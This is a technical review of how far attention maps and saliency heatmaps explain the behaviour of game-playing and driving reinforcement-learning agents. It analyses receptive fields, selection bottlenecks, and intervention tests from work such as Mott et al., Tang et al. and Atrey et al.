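In Ms. Pacman, the choice of move was most sensitive to the area around the player's character, which matched the attention of one head. The value estimate was sensitive to the paths ahead, which matched the attention of another head. In the agent without attention or memory, the value estimate depended mostly on the score display.

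The blur test changes the input, so it is evidence that the output depends on what is near the bright cells. It also suggests that different heads affect different outputs. But Mott and colleagues show the match in example pictures and do not measure it over many frames.

Blurring is also a poor way to test trip wires. Blurring an area of uniform colour changes nothing, even if the agent would react to a bullet appearing there. Mott and colleagues make this point when they criticise perturbation methods for missing decisions based on something absent from the frame.

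### Removing the small weights

The third check changed the attention weights directly in the trained agent. Mott and colleagues set every weight $A_{i,j}$ below a chosen fraction t of the head's largest weight to zero, and then rescaled the rest to sum to 1:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,j}=\begin{cases}A_{i,j}&\text{if }A_{i,j}\ge t\,\max A\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad A'_{i,j}=\frac{\tilde{A}_{i,j}}{\sum\tilde{A}}$$

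The table compares the scores at t = 0.1 with those of the unchanged agent, using 15 runs for each setting.

| Game | Score with small weights removed (% of original) |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88 ± 11 |
| Ms. Pacman | 89 ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116 ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98 ± 12 |

The scores stayed broadly similar, though the uncertainties are large enough to hide a moderate loss in Breakout or Ms. Pacman. The agent can play about as well without the dim cells, so it probably gets little important information from them.

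This test is stricter for some heads than for others because its cutoff scales with the head's largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.5, the test removes everything below 0.05. If the largest weight is 0.01, it removes only weights below 0.001, which is about half of what each cell would get if attention were spread evenly. Mott and colleagues report that some heads are sharply peaked and others more diffuse, so the test may have removed very little from the diffuse ones.

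The test also kept all the bright cells, so it can't show which of them the agent needs. The opposite experiment would remove the bright cells and leave the dim ones. Because the results are total scores, some moves may also have changed without affecting the score much.

### A grid cell is not a patch of pixels

The three checks don't settle the main objection to these maps, which is that a cell may contain information from more than the pixels beneath it. The bottleneck ensures only that new visual information reaches the LSTM through the weighted cells. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention to features a network has already computed from attention that selects raw patches before any processing. Mott and colleagues' agent attends to computed features, which may depend on a much larger part of the screen.

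A cell's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains how to calculate this area from the sizes of the layers. If layer ℓ has windows k units wide and moves them s units at a time, the width r of the receptive field and the spacing d between neighbouring cells, both in pixels, are

$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,d_{\ell-1},\qquad d_\ell=s_\ell\,d_{\ell-1}$$

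with r and d both equal to 1 for a single pixel. The sizes in the appendix to Mott and colleagues' paper give the following result for the current frame.

| Layer | Window width | Step | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second convolution | 4 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| ConvLSTM | 3 | 1 | 36 | 8 |

Each heatmap cell covers about 8 by 8 pixels, but the information in it can come from an area of 36 by 36 pixels, which is about 20 times as large and spans more than a fifth of the screen's width. Away from the edges, every pixel lies in the receptive fields of 16 to 25 cells, so an attention head can get information about that pixel from any of them.

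The exact width of the receptive field is uncertain because the main text mentions three convolutional layers but the appendix lists two. The two listed layers already reduce the frame to 27 by 20 cells, so a third would have to keep the grid the same size. A third layer with windows 3 units wide would widen the receptive field to 52 pixels.

These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that pixels near the centre usually have the most influence and that the effective area is only a fraction of the full receptive field. The match between attention and blur in Ms. Pacman also suggests that cells keep much of their local information. Training can produce exceptions to these tendencies.

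The ConvLSTM adds information from earlier frames. As *Convolutional LSTM Network* (2015) explains, each cell's next state depends on the new input and the past states of its neighbours. With 3 by 3 windows, information can move one cell in any direction at each step, so a cell can contain information from an area 36 + 16n pixels wide in the frame n steps earlier. For a cell in the middle of the grid, eight steps are enough to cover the full width of the screen. The agent repeats each action for four game frames, so eight steps take about half a second at the usual 60 frames per second.

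Mott and colleagues confirmed in their reply to NeurIPS that the ConvLSTM can carry information forward in time, locally through convolutions. The blur test helps little here because it altered only the last of more than 200 frames and left intact whatever the ConvLSTM had stored from earlier ones.

This recurrent leakage particularly weakens the trip-wire interpretation. A bright cell on an empty part of the screen may already contain information about a bullet 15 pixels away, or about where the bullet was a moment ago. The head would then be tracking the bullet through a nearby cell, although the heatmap seems to show it attending to empty space. Bright corridors in Ms. Pacman could likewise contain information about ghosts outside them.

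The LSTM also has a memory, so a move may depend on something the agent attended to several seconds earlier, which a heatmap of the current frame wouldn't show.

The way Nikulin and colleagues draw their own attention maps makes the first problem visible. They colour each cell's whole receptive field in proportion to its attention, so the maps from their standard network are very coarse. A second network with smaller receptive fields produces crisp maps but scores lower, which they present as a trade-off.

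Their results suggest that the smaller receptive fields may not be the main cause of the lower scores. The second network also adds up all its cells, and this step alone lowered the scores of the standard network. When both networks add up their cells, the one with smaller receptive fields has the higher average in four of six games. Small receptive fields combined with a position code might therefore lower scores less, but Nikulin and colleagues did not test this combination.

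### A driving network with a way around the bottleneck

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) applies a related design to a network developed at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The network receives a top-down drawing of the car's surroundings instead of camera images. Separate layers of the drawing show the road map, speed limits, traffic lights, the planned route and other road users. The network predicts the car's next ten positions from these layers.

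The attention branch turns the whole drawing into a 50 by 50 grid, weights the cells, adds position codes and combines everything into a single vector. A second branch passes what Kim and Bansal call the dense scene context, such as the geometry and connections of the lanes, directly to the part that predicts the car's path. They added it because forcing such information through the bottleneck either spread the attention widely or made the predictions worse.

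The attention map therefore can't show everything the network uses. It is most informative about other vehicles and pedestrians, because the second branch is meant to omit them. A bright spot on a stop sign is harder to interpret, because the road map shows stop signs and crosswalks as well as lanes, so the network probably receives them through both branches. Kim and Bansal make a similar criticism of an earlier driving model, which received the whole scene in addition to the objects selected by attention.

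The bottleneck made the maps more concentrated, as measured by their entropy. It also slightly improved the predicted paths, whereas ordinary attention made them worse. Adding position codes concentrated the maps further but slightly reduced accuracy.

Kim and Bansal also edited the drawing to see how the attention map would change. When they removed the vehicles ahead, attention moved to a stop sign, and when they changed a red light to green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. These examples show that the attention responds sensibly to the scene, but determining how much the predicted path depends on the highlighted objects would require measuring how the path changed.

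In some failures, the attention map did not highlight oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal suggest that either the network failed to detect the lanes or the attention failed to explain its behaviour. The latter is quite possible because information about the lanes can bypass attention and reach the prediction through the second branch.

### Keeping attention aligned with the pixels

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), Pham and Cangelosi aim to make each attention weight correspond to a definite block of pixels. They begin with convolutions whose windows don't overlap, so each cell contains information from only its own block. A small network scores each cell, and a softmax turns the scores into a single attention mask. The agent multiplies the cells by this mask and only then applies ordinary, overlapping convolutions.

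They argue that Mott and colleagues' maps are displaced from the objects they seem to highlight. In Space Invaders, for example, the attention on enemies is shifted to the upper left in one head and to the lower left in another. Their explanation is partly geometric. If windows of width L move S pixels at a time across an image of width W, simply stretching the map to the size of the image displaces the left edge of cell m by

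$$D_x=mS\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

With 8-pixel windows, 4-pixel steps and an image 160 pixels wide, the displacement grows from zero at the left edge to about 4 pixels at the right. It is zero everywhere when L equals S, as in Pham and Cangelosi's design.

This formula is unlikely to explain the shifts in Mott and colleagues' maps. It assumes the network adds no padding around the image, but their grid of 27 by 20 cells is only possible with padding. The formula also gives the same displacement for every head, whereas the observed shifts go in different directions. A better explanation is the overlap itself, which Pham and Cangelosi also discuss. Many cells can contain information about the same enemy, and different heads may learn to attend to different cells.

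Non-overlapping windows solve this problem, and there is no recurrent layer before the mask to bring in information from elsewhere. The main version processes four consecutive frames together, so some ambiguity about time remains. A moving ball leaves a trail on the mask, and we can't tell which of the four positions matters.

The design has other limitations. A cell's score depends only on the contents of its block, so the agent's memory can't direct its attention, and two blocks that look the same must get the same weight. The mask therefore can't single out one empty spot among many, as a trip wire would require.

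Pham and Cangelosi's mask is also a weaker bottleneck than Mott and colleagues' sum. Multiplying a cell by 0.001 shrinks its numbers but keeps them separate from those of other cells, and later layers can enlarge them again. A dark area on the mask could therefore still influence the agent's move. In a sum, a cell with such a small weight is mixed with much larger contributions, so its information is harder to recover.

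The alignment did not reduce performance much. Over 57 games, Pham and Cangelosi report two human-normalised averages, 944% and 157%, compared with 955% and 146% for a version with overlapping windows. They label the larger figure in each pair as the median, probably by mistake, since a few very high Atari scores usually pull the mean far above the median. Using only the non-overlapping part gave lower scores of 896% and 134%.

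The evidence that the explanations are better is weaker. Pham and Cangelosi compared the masks by eye and judged their own clear and accurate in all 57 games. They called Mott and colleagues' maps hard to understand in several games that the agent had learned to play, including Boxing and Crazy Climber. They were judging plausibility, and a confusing map may still reflect what the agent uses. They did not test whether removing bright or dark blocks changed the agent's moves, although the results would be unusually easy to interpret because each cell in their design corresponds to a known block of pixels.

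## A driving agent limited to ten image patches

Pham and Cangelosi's mask only dims parts of the screen, whereas the agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) discards most of the picture. It cuts each frame into 529 patches, keeps ten, and passes on only their coordinates. Anyone can draw the ten patches on the frame, so Tang and colleagues call the agent's policy "directly interpretable in pixel space".

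### From 529 patches to ten positions

The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a 7 by 7 pixel window across it in steps of 4 pixels. The window fits in 23 positions along each side, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. Each patch holds 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values taken straight from the frame, so unlike a cell in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent, it can't contain information from its surroundings.

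Two learned matrices turn each patch into a key and a query, with four numbers in each. Comparing the keys with the queries in the usual way gives an attention matrix A with 529 rows and 529 columns. Tang and colleagues interpret it as a vote. Each patch has one vote, which it divides among all the patches, including itself, and $A_{ij}$ is the fraction that patch i gives to patch j. A patch's importance is the sum of its column:

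$$s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{529}A_{ij}$$

The agent sorts the patches by this score and keeps the top ten.

The agent passes the centre coordinates of the ten patches to an LSTM with 16 units, which outputs the driving action. Unlike a transformer, it has no value vectors to average using the attention weights. The LSTM receives only 20 numbers per frame, none of which describes what a patch looks like.

Many different attention matrices therefore lead to the same move. The top patch could have a score of 12 or 40, and the LSTM would receive the same numbers as long as the top ten stayed in the same order. Tang and colleagues' pictures shade more important patches in a more opaque white, so the opacity could change without affecting the move. The choice of patches is less arbitrary, because replacing one patch with another changes the LSTM's input.

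### Evolution instead of gradients

Gradient-based training relies on small changes in the parameters producing small changes in the output. Selecting the top ten patches breaks this connection. A slight change to the query matrix usually leaves the same patches in the same order, so their coordinates stay the same, but occasionally it swaps two patches and the coordinates jump.

Tang and colleagues therefore used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, it draws 256 sets of parameters from a probability distribution, runs an agent with each set, and shifts the distribution towards the sets that score best. It also tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which is practical only for small networks. This agent has only 3,667 parameters: 592 for the keys, 592 for the queries and 2,483 for the LSTM and its output.

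The agent learned two games separately. In CarRacing, it drives around a randomly generated track seen from above. Covering the whole track earns 1,000 points, and each step subtracts 0.1. In DoomTakeCover, it dodges fireballs and earns one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. A game counts as solved when the average score over 100 runs exceeds 900 in CarRacing or 750 in DoomTakeCover.

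The table compares the patch agent with Ha and Schmidhuber's world-model agent, two evolved versions of that design, and an agent trained with PPO, a standard gradient-based method. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
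| World model, evolved (GA) | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | – |
| World model, evolved with protected diversity (DIP) | 4,733,485 | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | – |

The patch agent has the highest average score in both games, but its lead over the world model in DoomTakeCover is too small to be meaningful given how widely the scores vary. Tang and colleagues say the agent has at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods. This is true of the world models, but the PPO agent has only about 120 times as many parameters as the patch agent.

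On ordinary frames, the ten patches mostly lie along the edges of the road in CarRacing, moving to a bend before the car turns, and cover fireballs and monsters in DoomTakeCover. Tang and colleagues were surprised that the agent could play using positions alone, since the LSTM can't distinguish a fireball from a wall. They explain that the vote and the LSTM evolve together. If the vote nearly always picks road edges, the LSTM can treat every position as road edge.

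### Changing the scenery

Tang and colleagues next changed the games' appearance without retraining the agents. In CarRacing, they altered the colours of the road and grass, added black bars at the sides, or placed a red blob near the car.

| Agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
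| World model, evolved (GA) | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

The DoomTakeCover comparison included only two agents. The patch agent's score fell from 1,125 to 934 with higher walls, to 1,120 with a new floor texture and to 1,035 with a floating sign. The world-model agent's score fell from 959 to between 218 and 243.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the world model does badly because it learned to compress frames well enough to reconstruct them. Its compressed description includes the scenery, so a new blob changes the controller's input. The input to the patch agent's LSTM changes only if the blob changes which patches the agent selects.

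However, the blob barely affected the PPO agent or the evolved world model either, so an agent doesn't need an attention bottleneck to cope with it. The patch agent's advantage is clearer with the new colours and side bars, but those scores are evidence of robust driving, not a direct test of whether the marked patches explain its steering. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were "catered to attention-based methods" and left the important objects unchanged.

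### A fake lane and a cat

The agent's failures are a better test of the heatmap, because in these cases the marked patches move away from the road.

When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane beside the real one, the ten patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. Like the fish pasted into Seaquest, this is good evidence that the agent's moves depend on the added object. It is also evidence against interpreting the heatmap as a sign that the agent has learned which road to stay on. Tang and colleagues don't report how often this happened or whether agents without attention make the same mistake.

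They also replaced the grass with online videos. When the background showed a cat, the patches moved to its white belly and the car stopped. The LSTM receives only the positions of the ten patches, which no longer marked the road. It has no information about the cat's appearance, although the paper describes the agent as stopping "to look at the cat". The heatmap is useful here because it immediately suggests what went wrong.

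*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* gives no scores for the videos, but *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) tested the same kind of agent with four pictures as backgrounds. The agent's score fell from 901 to between −107 and −56. The paper also tested two additions that process the frame before the agent selects ten items: NetRand, which randomises part of a network during training, and AttentionNeuron, an attention layer that accepts patches in any order.

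| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| With NetRand | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| With AttentionNeuron | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

AttentionNeuron helps on all four backgrounds but makes the selection harder to interpret. It combines information from the whole frame into a new grid of vectors, and the agent picks ten of these instead of ten patches, so a selected vector no longer corresponds to a known square of pixels. The paper's heatmaps therefore show the attention in the AttentionNeuron layer, which comes before the selection.

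### Driving by the noise

When Tang and colleagues filled the background with random noise, the agent trained on grass failed, scoring −58. An agent trained from scratch on the noisy version got around the track with an average score of 577, although every patch it selected was on the noise rather than the road.

The positions of the noise patches can reveal where the road is, because there are no patches on the road. Anyone who took the heatmap as a picture of what matters would miss this and conclude that the agent ignores the road. The web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* describes the agent as having learned to avoid the marked places. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest more specifically that it estimates the lane's position from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen.

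Suppose the road covers a fifth of the screen's width and the ten patches fall at random on the noise around it. The table gives the average number of patches in each half of the screen, where 0 is the left edge and 1 is the right edge.

| Position of the road | Patches in left half | Patches in right half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

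The half with fewer patches contains more of the road. With ten patches, the count is only a rough guide to this, because chance alone typically changes it by about 1.5. With twenty patches, the average difference between the halves doubles, but the chance variation rises only to about 2.2. This explanation fits the scores, which were 452, 577 and 660 for agents with five, ten and twenty patches.

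Neither account includes a direct test. An experimenter could shift the positions sent to the LSTM to one side and check whether the car steers the other way.

A deletion test could easily mislead here. If an experimenter painted over the ten marked patches, ten other noise patches would replace them, probably with a similar left-right split, and the car might drive much as before. Covering the road with noise would remove the gap the agent relies on, even though the heatmap never marked the road. The agent's moves depend on the positions of the marked patches, but its policy is about the road.

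It is still unclear why the agent never learned to select the road. One possible reason comes from the 2025 version of the agent, described below. Its developers found that once the controller has adapted to one attention strategy, it is hard to evolve another, because changing what the attention selects disrupts the controller.

Selections can carry information in other models too. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train one network to select parts of an input and another to predict from them. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel can't show which digit it belongs to, so the selecting network must have recognised the digit and used the pixel's position as a code. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* uses the term "encoding explanations"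 for selections that predict better than the selected values alone would allow.

In L2X, this is an unwanted side effect of training, but the driving agent's LSTM receives only the patches' positions. This bottleneck is very narrow, since an ordered choice of ten patches out of 529 can carry about 90 bits, while the frame's colour values contain more than 220,000. But those 90 bits can depend on almost any part of the picture, because every patch helps determine which ten are selected, though the small key and query matrices limit how complex a code the agent could learn.

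### The influence of unselected patches

Tang and Ha's statement that the agent "makes decisions solely on these patches, ignoring the rest" is misleading, because the 519 patches outside the top ten account for 519 of the 529 votes. The next table uses an invented agent that keeps only one of three patches to show how a discarded patch can affect the result.

| Patch casting the vote | Votes for red marker | Votes for road edge | Votes for grass |
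|---|---|---|---|
| Red marker | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Road edge | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The red marker wins. If the grass then changes colour and its votes become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, while the other two rows stay the same, the totals become 0.9, 1.6 and 0.5, and the road edge wins. The grass has changed the LSTM's input without getting any more votes, but the heatmap marks only the road edge.

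In a real frame, the background could have a large combined effect. The agent adds no position code to its patches, so patches with identical pixels cast identical votes, and all the patches in a large area of plain grass vote the same way. Replacing the grass with a video changes all those votes and introduces new patches that can be among the ten selected. The published tests don't separate these two effects. A test could do so by restoring the original grass patches' votes in the matrix and leaving the rest of the new frame's votes unchanged.

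Jethani and colleagues describe a similar omission in medicine. A blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk. An explanation that lists only the selected image omits the blood test that determined the choice. Jethani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training a selecting network and a predicting network together favours explanations that omit such inputs.

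Newer image classifiers can have the same problem. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), one network examines the whole image and selects regions, and a second network classifies the image using only the pixels in those regions. The rest of the image can still influence which regions the first network selects. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) mentions methods that choose features step by step without access to the full set. In these methods, a feature the model has not yet received can't affect the next choice.

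### Doom's status panel

In DoomTakeCover, some of the ten patches fall on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the picture of the player's face. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses these patches as reference points for estimating its distance from the fireballs, but they did not test this.

Their guess may be wrong, because a panel that doesn't move adds little as an anchor when the LSTM already receives each fireball's position on a fixed scale. The detailed panel may instead fill leftover places, since the agent must select ten patches even when there are few fireballs. The number of panel patches could then indicate how many fireballs are on the screen. To test either idea, one could cover the panel, or keep its patches out of the top ten, and measure how long the agent survives.

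### Selecting regions instead of patches

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) replaced the square patches with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour. The agent reduces the frame to at most eight colours, treats each connected area as one region, and describes each region with 11 numbers for its colour, position, size and shape. It then selects a region by voting, much as with the patches, and passes the centre of that region to the LSTM.

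A frame contains only about 11 to 13 regions on average, so the attention step is much smaller. For a fair comparison, Pinto and Tavares retrained the patch agent with the same reduced training budget as their own agent. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 3,667 | 889 ± 6 | 959 ± 59 |
| One region | 1,406 | 910 ± 1 | 931 ± 57 |
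| Ten regions | 2,671 | – | 1,193 ± 75 |

The agent that selects one region does better in CarRacing and about equally well in DoomTakeCover, and it trained about 2.6 times faster. The version with ten regions scores higher in DoomTakeCover, but its larger convolution windows and longer keys and queries may also contribute.

Whole regions are easier to recognise on a heatmap than scattered squares, but the policy may still be tracking something other than the marked region. In CarRacing, the agent selects the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction the car must turn. The shape of that area depends on where the road cuts through the grass, so its centre carries information about the road. In a trained agent, the red markers at a bend can also vote for the grass beside them, which illustrates how an unselected region might influence the choice.

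In DoomTakeCover, the agent with one region ignores the fireballs because they disappear when it reduces the number of colours, before the vote. It selects the monster farthest to the right and moves rhythmically from side to side. The monsters aim at its current position, so it can avoid most fireballs by moving continuously.

Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent may also rely on regular movement and not use the fireballs' positions, even though its heatmap marks them. But equal scores don't prove the two agents play the same way, and the version with ten regions does seem to react more to fireballs. Giving the patch agent's LSTM fireball positions from a different run would test this. If the agent survived just as long, the bright patches on the fireballs would explain little about how it dodges them.

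## Testing what heatmaps say about game-playing agents

Researchers often infer a game-playing agent's strategy from a heatmap, as with the fireballs in Doom. Atrey and colleagues examined how often anyone had tested such explanations.

### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

A search of 90 papers found 11 that used heatmaps as evidence for claims about an agent. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims, all about Atari games.

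| Source of the heatmap | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring small areas | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hiding whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route. The researchers added a pellet right beside a path the agent knew from training, and the agent did not eat it. In another test, a Space Invaders agent that preferred to shoot from the left kept doing so after the researchers inverted the enemy formation, and it failed to clear the ships. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, and in further runs it died mainly of suffocation.

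The nine attention claims come from only two papers, five from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues. Mott and colleagues did intervene on their agent, by pasting an extra fish into Seaquest. But their five listed claims are about trip wires, corridors and the tracking of objects, which the fish test doesn't settle. The table shows zero because it counts only experiments that directly tested a listed claim.

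*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey as finding that only 7% of claims were "experimentally verified". The 7% is the share of claims that were tested by experiment, so the other 93% may be true or false.

### A claim that can fail

For some of the 46 claims, it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute them. One says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear how such an agent would differ from one that had simply learned to shoot at divers. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

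$$\{X\}\text{ is salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{R\}\text{ resulting in }\{B\}$$

X is something on the screen, R is what the agent has learned to represent, and B is behaviour that an observer can measure. A popular idea is that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, the gaps they dig through the wall of bricks. Written in terms of X, R and B, the idea is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the paddle to send the ball there. The network does not change after training, so if it has learned to identify tunnels, a tunnel in a different place should be salient too.

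To check such predictions, Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state, its internal record of where everything is, and let the game draw the new frame. They did this in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games. Blurring or masking pixels leaves the state unchanged and creates pictures the game would never draw, so the network's reaction to them may have little to do with normal play. A change of state also carries over into later frames, so a fish added to the state, unlike the pasted fish, could die when the submarine shot it.

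Changing the game state can make the results hard to interpret. Moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so we can't tell which change affected the agent's behavior. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They prefer changes that keep the relevant concept intact, such as mirroring the screen.

### Breakout's tunnel

Atrey and colleagues applied the recipe to convolutional agents trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, and computed heatmaps with three methods, which used gradients, blurring and the hiding of objects. In Breakout, they shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, along with the tunnel through it. The tunnel became less salient when shifted left and more salient when shifted right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the original saliency pattern did not return.

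This counts against a general ability to recognise tunnels. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them, since a tunnel elsewhere is unfamiliar. The experiment also measured only salience, not where the agent sent the ball, so the behavioural part of the claim remains untested.

### Amidar's score

Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. In the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have memorised which move goes with which score. To test this, Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, with 50 samples for each alteration. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's salience, both relative to unaltered play.

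| What happened to the score | Correlation, hiding objects | Correlation, blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.12 | −0.09 |

All four changes affected the agent's rewards, usually because the agent died early. But the score stayed about as salient as before, so nobody could have told from the heatmap which version of the game the agent was playing badly.

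According to the main text, all but one of the correlations in the first column are statistically insignificant, but in the appendix only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. All the correlations are weak, and the method may account for part of them. When an agent died, Atrey and colleagues set the salience to zero and froze the reward, so an early death lowered both numbers.

Changing the score changed how well the agent played, so its moves do depend on the score, as the heatmap suggested. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent uses a particular strategy. The losses are consistent with an agent that looks up its moves by score, but also with one that gets confused when the score behaves in ways it never did in training.

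### Enemies near and far

Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured enemies' distance from the player and their salience over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved enemies closer or farther away and measured again. If near enemies are more salient, the correlation between distance and salience should be negative.

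| Heatmap | Ordinary play, range over five enemies | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding objects | −0.28 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradients | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 |

The first range leaves out a value of −0.298, probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the p-value printed beside it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience depends on distance very weakly, if at all. With blurring, all five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction during ordinary play, but only one did after the intervention moved them, which shows why the intervention was worth doing.

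Distance here means horizontal plus vertical distance regardless of walls, so an enemy just behind a wall counts as near although it may be many steps away. As in Breakout, nobody measured whether the agent avoided enemies.

### What carries over to attention

The three cases are relevant to whether people can infer an agent's strategy from a bright region in a heatmap. People make this inference in the same way whatever method produced the heatmap. None of these agents had an attention layer, so the cases are not evidence about attention weights.

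Two of the four claims by Nikulin and colleagues are about the Breakout tunnel, and a third is about Seaquest. In Seaquest, attention concentrates on the oxygen bar as it runs low, and the submarine then rises for air. Stated in the recommended form, the claim is that the bar is salient because the agent has learned to detect a low oxygen supply and surfaces in response. An experimenter could test this by lowering the supply in the game's state while the submarine is hunting and checking whether the submarine rises early. If it rose only at its usual time, the agent might be following a schedule.

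Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory, such as the one built by Mott and colleagues. The agent's memory retains traces of the first change, so its later reactions reflect both that change and the new one.

### Recoloured bricks and a useless ball

Heatmaps work better when researchers use them to predict what an agent depends on. Beylier and colleagues added up the saliency on each object, averaged it over a fixed set of frames, and compared agents trained with four algorithms on the same network design. What they call "attention" is relevance computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, and the networks have no attention weights.

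In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict the reward each move will bring, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. Beylier and colleagues then changed the bricks' colour. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game, so this weakness could not have been detected from those scores alone.

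They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that gave no reward. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, it mostly chose the one with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents still sometimes went for the useless ball, which also kept some saliency.

Both experiments support claims about dependence. They also compare agents on the same frames, so an object's size or contrast can't explain why one agent's map differs from another's.

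### Where people look

An agent whose map matches the places where skilled players look may not be playing for the same reasons they are. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the maps of PPO agents with human gaze in six Atari games. The human data came from Atari-HEAD, a set of eye-tracking recordings in which expert players advanced the game almost frame by frame. Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. The agents had no attention layer, and their maps came from the blur test.

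One measure was the ordinary correlation between the two maps. The other was the KL divergence, here without a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Q is the human map and P is the agent's, and each sums to 1. If people look only at the ball, an agent with half its map on the ball scores 0.69, and an agent with a tenth of its map there scores 2.30. The score is high mainly when the agent's map gives little weight to what people look at.

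Training raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.32. For comparison, the gaze predictor reached 0.56 against real eye movements. PPO agents trained from different random seeds correlated far more with one another, at 0.92, than with people.

During training, similarity to people and game score had a correlation of 0.81. A high correlation isn't surprising because both rise with practice, although similarity to a map of moving objects correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.40. Comparing finished agents from different algorithms avoids this problem, and the correlation between similarity to people and score then averaged 0.63.

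Guo and colleagues also looked at the frames just before an agent lost a life. The maps were less human-like than usual in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent often missed an enemy that a person would watch, but more human-like in Ms. Pacman and Seaquest. In one frame, the Ms. Pacman agent's map covers the ghost, as a person's gaze would, but the agent still runs into it. An agent can make a fatal move even when its map is human-like, much as vision-language models can attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly.

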